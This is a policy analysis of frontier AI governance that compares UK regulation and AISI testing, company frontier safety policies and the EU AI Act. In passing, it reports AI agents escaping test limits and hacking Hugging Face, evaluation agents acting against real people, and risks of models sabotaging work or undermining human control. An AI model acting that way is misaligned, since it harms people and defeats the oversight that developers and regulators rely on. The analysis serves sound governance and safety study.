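The argument from breadth concerns the right-hand column. It would apply to the mediocre model even if AI stopped improving. The government could address much of the problem without regulating models, by helping regulators work together. DSIT was already setting up a central team to find risks that fell between regulators' remits.

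*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, shows that the breadth of AI's uses and its long supply chains can by themselves justify duties on developers. The report is largely about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The case for letting people harmed by a biased model bring a claim against its developer does not depend on concerns about bioweapons.

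Only the argument from dangerous ability, which concerns the bottom row, supports the claim that use-based frameworks miss high-capability hazards. When DSIT explained what was wrong with the context-based approach, it gave this argument only a few sentences, on surprising capabilities. Most of its detailed examples were about breadth or liability. Elsewhere in the response, however, DSIT discussed the use of AI to design weapons and the possibility of AI agents actively reducing human control.

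The proposed remedy also fits the second argument better. DSIT chose thresholds based on computation and tests in risky subjects, whereas a threshold aimed mainly at breadth would more naturally count a model's users or the sectors that depend on it. DSIT's thresholds would cover a dangerous new model as soon as it finished training, before it had any customers, but not a mediocre model that half the country's employers relied on. The choice of thresholds is therefore better evidence that DSIT took dangerous capabilities seriously than the sentence critics are most likely to quote.

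The specialised virus tool is a problem for DSIT's view that narrow systems were more likely than general-purpose ones to fall within an existing regulator's remit. That view makes sense for a model that reads X-rays, but it is less convincing for a biological design tool that anyone can download, because the authorities that inspect laboratories don't usually vet software. DSIT did allow that narrow systems with dangerous capabilities might need different measures.

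### The promised law

DSIT also set conditions for legislating. The government would have to conclude that existing measures were inadequate, that existing legal powers couldn't deal with the risks, and that it couldn't count on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures effectively. It would also need to know of a targeted measure that would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

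Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* still referred to a "forthcoming UK frontier AI regulation Bill". In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* reported that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

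Disagreement about what the law should do probably explains some of the delay. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* pointed out that there was no consensus on which risks were most pressing, and that there was major uncertainty about future capabilities and how to evaluate them. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

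By then most of DSIT's conditions seemed close to being met. Existing powers were insufficient, since no authority could require a developer to hand over a model for testing. Voluntary measures had also had problems from the start. The remaining condition, finding a measure that works without harming innovation too much, is much harder to judge, and a government that wants to wait can always say it hasn't yet found one.

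### Testing without powers

Instead of a law, the UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. AISI chooses which systems to test by their capability. In its first year, it concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the best existing models at general tasks. Its *Fourth progress report* describes an April 2024 exercise that tested models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and autonomous action, and also tested their safeguards. RepliBench later added more detailed tests of self-replication.

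Britain therefore regulates AI by its use and tests it by its capability, but no law connects the tests to the regulation. Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model would greatly help a novice make a pathogen, and the developer disagrees. AISI can explain its results to the company and warn ministers, but it can't delay the release. DSIT said from the start that AISI was not a regulator and would not declare any system "safe".

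Informal influence can still achieve a lot. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings help companies make deployment decisions. Companies may well prefer to learn of a weakness from AISI before a criminal exploits it.

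But this influence depends on companies giving AISI access to their models. Leading developers promised it priority access at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. By May 2024, it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to a report by MPs that Rowe summarised in *MPs on AI*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that AISI's access had been under threat and still depended on the companies' goodwill.

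The AI Security Institute (AISI) also interrupted some testing because of its own mistakes. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents acted against real people during an evaluation in July 2026. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but during those weeks Britain was less able to check models for the abilities involved in the incident.

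### The commitments of autumn 2026

Pressure for a law grew after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

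Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised at the United Nations on 22 September to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies, and to work towards shared global principles and standards. These would secure the transparency and access that governments need to prepare for AI's dangers, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). President Trump rejects global AI rules of this kind (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026), so an agreement that binds American developers looks unlikely soon.

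The AI Security Institute (AISI) followed on 12 October with a blog post about how developers should manage the risks. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Unlike the white paper's clothes shop example, AISI's post concerns the most capable models, at a stage when they may have no outside users.

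AISI wrote, however, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to develop good practice with the industry, which might later inform formal technical standards. There is a reasonable case for developing good practice first, because a legal duty to follow a bad test could be worse than no duty, but it leaves developers free to ignore the advice.

The government presented its wider plans on the same day. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison is apt, but it also shows a weakness in the current arrangements. AISI has over a hundred technical experts but needs developers' permission to examine their models, whereas the 1833 law allowed its four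 inspectors to enter a mill without the owner's consent.

Narayan also said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The nearest opportunity to do so is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government will explore strengthening the bill and the wider regime to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including agents that evade human oversight. It will also look at how to report serious incidents and near misses.

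The Cabinet Office expects to work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that many of the new duties would fall on the hospitals and utilities. These duties would be useful downstream defences of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but they wouldn't require a developer to find out what its model could do before releasing it.

### What is binding

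By mid-November 2026 the main measures had the following legal force.

| Measure | Who it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| The five AI principles | Regulators, within their own sectors | Introduced without a statutory duty |
| Data protection, equality and medical-device law | Mostly organisations that use AI or sell it for a regulated purpose | Binding |
| AISI's testing before release | Developers that agree to it | Voluntary |
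| AISI's technical best practice | Developers of the most capable models | Voluntary and still in development |
| AI changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Probably operators of essential services | Under consideration |

Some binding laws do apply to developers. For example, the data protection regulator can act against a developer that mishandles personal data, and the medicines regulator can have an unsafe device taken off the market. But the duties these laws impose don't become stricter when a model becomes able to help someone develop a pathogen.

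The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Among them, the UK has not defined acceptable harm, has no statutory power to obtain models, has insufficient controls on internal use and training, and has no power to halt a deployment. The committee thought that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. At present, if a general-purpose model has a dangerous ability that no sector regulator covers, its developer decides whether the risk is acceptable.

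Legislation would also have limits. The committee noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have much more trouble stopping people from using a foreign model once its weights were free to download.

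## Companies' frontier safety policies

No British authority can make a developer hold back a dangerous model, so the developer decides whether to release it. Most of the largest developers have published rules for making that decision, known as frontier safety policies. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one. These policies began as voluntary promises, but some laws now require large developers to publish something similar.

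### If-then commitments

Anthropic wanted a way to handle risks that don't exist when a company writes its policy but could appear quickly afterwards. Its solution was for the company to promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. People who disagree about whether today's models are dangerous can still agree to this, because someone who thinks no model will ever help make a pathogen loses nothing by promising to act if one does.

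For biological weapons, the steps are roughly these.

1. The company chooses a hazard, in this case chemical and biological weapons.
2. It sets a capability threshold. The lower of the two in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
3. It tests new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
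4. If a model has, the company applies the matching safeguards. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and protection against theft of the model's weights.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, it holds the model back. In the original policy Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment in that case, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

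This design avoids most of the faults that critics find in capability-agnostic frameworks. The company starts from a hazard, which an innocent statement of the model's purpose can't hide. It has to test for the hazard even if nobody has proposed a harmful use, and its duties become stricter as the model improves, even if the customers stay the same. The design still lacks an outside limit on risk, because the company itself picks the hazards, thresholds and safeguards.

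The tests also have to give a warning before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's original policy used a buffer for this. Suppose a test gives a warning once a model has a sixth of the "effective compute" (a measure that combines raw computation with improvements in efficiency) it would need to be dangerous, and the company repeats the test at every fourfold increase. A model that falls just short of the warning level at one test will have at most four sixths of the dangerous amount at the next, so the warning will come in time.

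When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods couldn't give the confident predictions such a buffer requires. It dropped the figure in October 2024. Since then it has had to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold, which at least puts the burden of proof on the company, where it belongs.

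### Where three companies draw the line

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI has two levels for each hazard. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
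|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Helps people with basic training make known weapons, or stands in for the rare experts needed for novel ones | High: helps people with basic training make known threats. Critical: helps experts make novel ones | Helps attackers with modest resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Cyber | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks many hardened systems without human help | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
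| AI research | Replaces the whole research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | High: equals a strong assistant for every researcher. Critical: improves AI by itself | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates any AI research team at Google |
| Autonomous replication | Threshold in 2023, only a checkpoint from 2024, no separate entry now | Studied as a "research category", with no threshold | Threshold in 2024, since replaced by one about undermining human control |

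None of the three policies has a specific threshold for autonomous replication in these versions, although models have become much better at it. Two previously did. Anthropic explained in 2024 that it had adopted its threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats, and had concluded that replication at the level it first considered didn't justify its stronger safeguards. If a model reached that level, Anthropic would instead do more testing and speed up its preparations.

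There is a reasonable case for not giving self-replication its own trigger. A model that can copy itself but has no harmful goals or other dangerous abilities might be mostly a nuisance. Anthropic now has a threshold for models that its staff rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, which is closer to what people fear a runaway model would do. But use-based frameworks handled replication worse than any other hazard, and the companies' policies don't give it a separate trigger either. The companies did consider one and decided against it, whereas a company following ISO/IEC 42001 might never think of it.

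OpenAI's method for choosing hazards could also leave gaps. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The requirement that a danger be measurable is practical, because it is hard to set a threshold for something nobody can measure. But it could also keep a hazard off the main list because tests for it are poor, regardless of how dangerous it is. NIST's rule against speculative risks had a similar weakness.

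More surprisingly, Anthropic's list sets no threshold for cyberattacks. The company tests for hacking ability and restricted some releases in 2026 because of it, but it didn't base those decisions on a threshold in its policy. The Oxford-led comparison with ISO standards showed this weakness of fixed lists.

### The safeguards of May 2025

The design's clearest success came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards its policy required for models that could help people with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could do this, but it couldn't rule it out as it had for earlier models, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

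Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop the classifiers. This is plausible, because a company that has publicly said it can't release a model without a safeguard has a strong commercial reason to finish the safeguard. ISO/IEC 42001 seems unlikely to have had the same effect, since a company could have met that standard with a line in its usage policy. Opus 4 was a general-purpose assistant like its predecessors, but it was treated more strictly because of what it might be able to do.

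The same month also showed the weakness of a policy that the company bound by it can edit. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat involved large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (tricks that get around the safeguards) than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees would be capable of stealing the model.

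This may well be right, but a reader can't easily tell whether a company changed its standard because it thought harder about a threat or because it noticed it was about to miss that standard. In either case, the company would publish a short amendment with a sensible explanation, and no outside body had to approve this amendment.

In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported earlier lapses that it judged to pose minimal risk. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because a test that understates what a model can do can make a dangerous model look safe.

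Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six because teams had been rushing to meet the deadline instead of developing better methods. At the pace METR estimated, the length of tasks that models can complete would more than triple in six months. Anthropic also required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model whose effective compute grew quickly would be assessed sooner.

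### When a threshold stops being a line

By 2026 Anthropic had found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one.

Anthropic's main example is biology. The company reports that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported didn't settle the question either.

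Suppose every dangerous model passes a quick test of virology knowledge. If hardly any harmless models pass, then passing is strong evidence that a model is dangerous. But if 80% of harmless models also pass, an evaluator who initially saw a 50% chance that a model was dangerous would raise this only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%, after it passed. Failing the test would still show that a model isn't dangerous, but the best models no longer fail.

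It similarly became harder to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but called confidently ruling this out "increasingly difficult" and said the judgement was more subjective than it would like. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. Rather than depend on that judgement alone, Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

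Treating "we can't rule it out" as "yes" is a good response to an ambiguous threshold when the safeguard imposes little burden. A company that does this will sometimes protect a harmless model, which wastes a few months of engineering and frustrates some biologists.

OpenAI did the same with a more burdensome safeguard. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing. A duty that began at release would not have covered this period.

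The precautionary approach becomes much harder to sustain as the required safeguards become more demanding. At the highest levels of capability, a company might need to protect its model's weights from the most capable intelligence services. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes this standard of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from governments. If a company had promised to pause unless it met that standard, an inconclusive test of whether its model needed such security might force it to stop while its competitors continued.

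### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, before reaching that point. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic could instead have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for openly rejecting that option.

For the threshold on automated AI research, Anthropic's own plans differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry. Its plans include ambitious security research and central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of threats from staff or from the models themselves. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no users, even teams backed by leading states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the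 model. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

Its reason is that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field, and the world could end up less safe.

This argument is a much better reason for a company not to adopt misuse safeguards alone than for it to tolerate risks from its own systems. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and only one blocks all help with pathogens. An attacker can use one of the other four, so the safeguard achieves little by itself. But suppose each company independently has a 1% chance per year that one of its own models commits catastrophic sabotage. If one company eliminates its risk, the annual chance of any such sabotage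 falls from about 4.9% to 3.9%, even if the others change nothing.

Anthropic would reply that a company that pauses also gives up its influence on other companies, and that this loss could outweigh the percentage point. That may be true, but it's very hard to check, and any company that wanted to keep building would like to believe it.

The new policy also replaced some commitments with non-binding public goals, which Anthropic sets out in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027, but it reported success in October 2026. Non-binding goals can evidently get work done,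 at least when the work doesn't require delaying a model.

### Competitors and marginal risk

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic, in an appendix, to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
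| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A close competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row isn't in the policy, but it follows from the other two and describes the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. That leaves the decision to the company when competition would make a pause most expensive.

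OpenAI has a similar clause. In April 2025 it announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as reported in *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). It set three conditions and would itself decide whether they were met: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

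Clauses of this kind depend on marginal risk. The baseline can creep upwards with every release, and comparing models with rivals' products creates another problem. If attackers can switch between five equally dangerous models, each company could truthfully report that its marginal risk was close to zero, even though the five models together create all of the danger.

Anthropic has partly guarded against this. It promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide whether to go ahead, but if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules make the reasoning visible and involve more people, though none of them can represent the other companies that contribute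 to the problem.

### How outsiders rate the policies

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the twelve policies and found that most had the same basic parts, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting work, and rules about when to test and who is accountable. Competing companies have therefore roughly agreed on a format, which helps anyone who wants to turn the promises into a standard or a law. However, policies with the same parts can still have very different contents.

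*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the content of the same number of policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so nearly half of what the researchers wanted wasn't in any policy.

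Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. These scores rate written policies, and a company could behave much better or worse than its policy. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. A company might also think some of the criteria don't suit AI, in which case a low score would partly reflect a disagreement about method. Still, it's odd for a policy about catastrophic risk not to say how much risk is acceptable.

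A threshold describes an ability, not a risk, so it can't supply that number by itself. The safeguards need a standard too. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and for covering misalignment during internal use. But it objects that the framework sets no level of assurance for the safeguards, so it "isn't much of a commitment". Without such a level, a filter that fails once in ten attempts could qualify as a safeguard just as well as one that fails once in 10,000.

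Anthropic now tries to fill this gap with risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. On models with harmful goals, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that a severe, pervasive problem that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that if there were one, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe.

How reassuring this is depends on what probabilities the words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk could be as high as 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If "very unlikely" instead means 0.1%, the remaining risk is at most 0.04%. Many people would accept the second risk but not the first, which is fifty times larger. Even so, an argument in this form is better than a bare threshold because critics can see which step to dispute.

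The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has a more basic objection. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), its researchers Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If evaluators try a hundred ways of getting a model to do something and all fail, a user might still succeed with another. Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that tests could forecast what future models would do, or reliably assess the risk from autonomous systems. They concluded that nobody should rely on tests as the main way of keeping AI safe.

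The precautionary reading of thresholds answers part of MIRI's objection. A company that applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out an ability needs to rule it out only to release a model without those safeguards, or to keep training without stronger ones. The objection therefore has little bearing on the decision to apply safeguards to Opus 4, but it is a serious problem for every decision that a model is still below a threshold.

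The companies also have a defence against being judged by the standards of older industries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, argues that conventional risk management may not suffice for the most advanced AI. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail. Any numerical limit an AI company set would be mostly guesswork, because nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a rate, and a model can gain new abilities between assessments.

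This is a good reason not to trust a precise estimate, but a much weaker reason to have no risk limit at all. A company can decide that it won't knowingly run more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and then admit that it doesn't know whether it is under that limit. That admission would be useful to the public, and setting a capability threshold doesn't lead a company to make it.

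### Who marks the work

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't assess its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. At least 200 employees see the full report and could blow the whistle if it were misleading.

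Anthropic went further than it had to by having METR review the section on automated AI research in its February risk report. METR (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. A company reviewing its own report might have missed the problem, or noticed it and not fixed it.

The terms of these reviews matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or vetoed its publication. To its credit, Anthropic removed nothing, but readers would not learn of a veto if a company used it.

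METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster AI progress would be at odds with promoting safety. The public therefore has to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement but still falls far short of being able to check the evidence.

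### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to apply. A company meets it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if its rate of progress doubles compared with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must seem likely.

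Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, the improvement in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised the definition on 8 July 2026 to settle whether AI counts as doubling progress when it only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI restores the old rate, then AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened, but progress isn't speeding up. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count because the threshold is meant to catch the beginning of runaway acceleration. The revision makes sense given that purpose, but it also made the threshold harder to meet at a time when the company was close to it.

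In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

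On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold. No one can measure AI progress that precisely, so if important duties depended on which side of the threshold the company was on, measurement error could determine whether they applied.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The day before, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged with some uncertainty not to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

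The policy allows for this because it includes a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". This matters for hazards that appear only at high capability. Benchmark results measure research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them will find out late. Anthropic had reason to know this, since it disclosed in an earlier version of the filing, on 2 November, that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

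When a company acts on expected progress, its judgement is even harder for outsiders to check. METR could examine the data on past progress, but Anthropic's redactions from its assessment included forecasts for future models. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. There's little reason to suspect Anthropic of skewing the forecast in this case, because declaring that it had met a threshold is, if anything, against its commercial interest. A company that used secret forecasts to show that it was still below a threshold would deserve much less trust.

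It is also unclear which duties the threshold triggers. Anthropic's plans for security research, record-keeping and tests of its models' behaviour apply at that point. But outside review is compulsory for reports on "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has said that its newest model doesn't qualify. Its commitment to delay covers models that it will "imminently develop", but only if no competitor is close behind. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

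So a company can reach the most serious threshold in its policy without having to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but argues that developers now need to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside AI companies, and to set speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

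## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Part of the legislation Amodei wants already exists in Europe. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. It also regulates hiring tools, exam-scoring software and many other systems according to their use. The original proposal contained only the rules about use.

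### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems into four groups. It would prohibit a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Providers of systems for high-risk uses would have to meet strict requirements before selling them. Providers of limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, would mainly have to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. All other systems were considered minimal risk and would carry no new duties. The final Act keeps this structure, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

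The proposal didn't mention general-purpose models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 almost a year earlier. A developer that offered such a model would probably have faced the chatbot rule at most. If another firm built a hiring tool on the model, that firm would have had to meet the high-risk requirements.

Under the proposal, the Commission could have added high-risk uses later, but only within eight listed areas, such as education, employment and policing. None of them covered a private person trying to make a pathogen, which makes the proposal the clearest case so far of a framework that can't include this hazard. A company following ISO/IEC 42001 can add bioweapon uplift to its own list of risks, but the EU would have had to change the law's categories.

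### How models entered the law

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, at first considered leaving general-purpose systems out. Under a draft from November 2021, offering such a system wouldn't by itself bring it under the Act. But the position the Council had agreed by December 2022 applied an adapted version of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might put to a high-risk use. A developer could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

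The European Parliament went further in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. It wanted to impose duties on the developers of every "foundation model", regardless of how the model was used. They would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts.

The main argument for both changes was that small firms building products on someone else's model would otherwise have carried all the legal responsibility for it. DSIT later made the same argument from breadth in Britain. Neither change made a developer's duties stricter as its model became more capable.

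That idea came in during the final negotiations in autumn 2023, when negotiators discussed stricter rules for only the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for models. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology, and they preferred codes of conduct. France and Germany also didn't want to burden their own promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

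Under the compromise of December 2023, most developers of general-purpose models have fairly light duties, such as documenting the model and respecting copyright. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" have to do much about safety, and a code of practice would set out the details of those duties. The tier was created partly out of concern about dangerous capabilities, but the wish to spare smaller European developers was probably just as important, since a high threshold was an easy way to exempt them.

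### The systemic-risk tier

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products built on the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health and safety.

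A model can enter the tier in two ways.

1. It has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes this if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.
2. The Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, the size of the model and its number of users. One of them presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

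A developer over the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. For example, it might show that training went badly and the model is far behind its competitors. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The definition of high-impact capabilities is strange because it compares a model with the most advanced models of the time. Suppose the best model of 2026 can help a novice make a pathogen. By 2028 it may be far behind the best models, but it will help the novice as much as before. Read literally, the definition would let the developer argue that the model had left the tier. In practice the compute presumption makes this argument harder, since the amount of computation used in training doesn't shrink when better models arrive.

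Developers in the tier must also evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks from development, release and use; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

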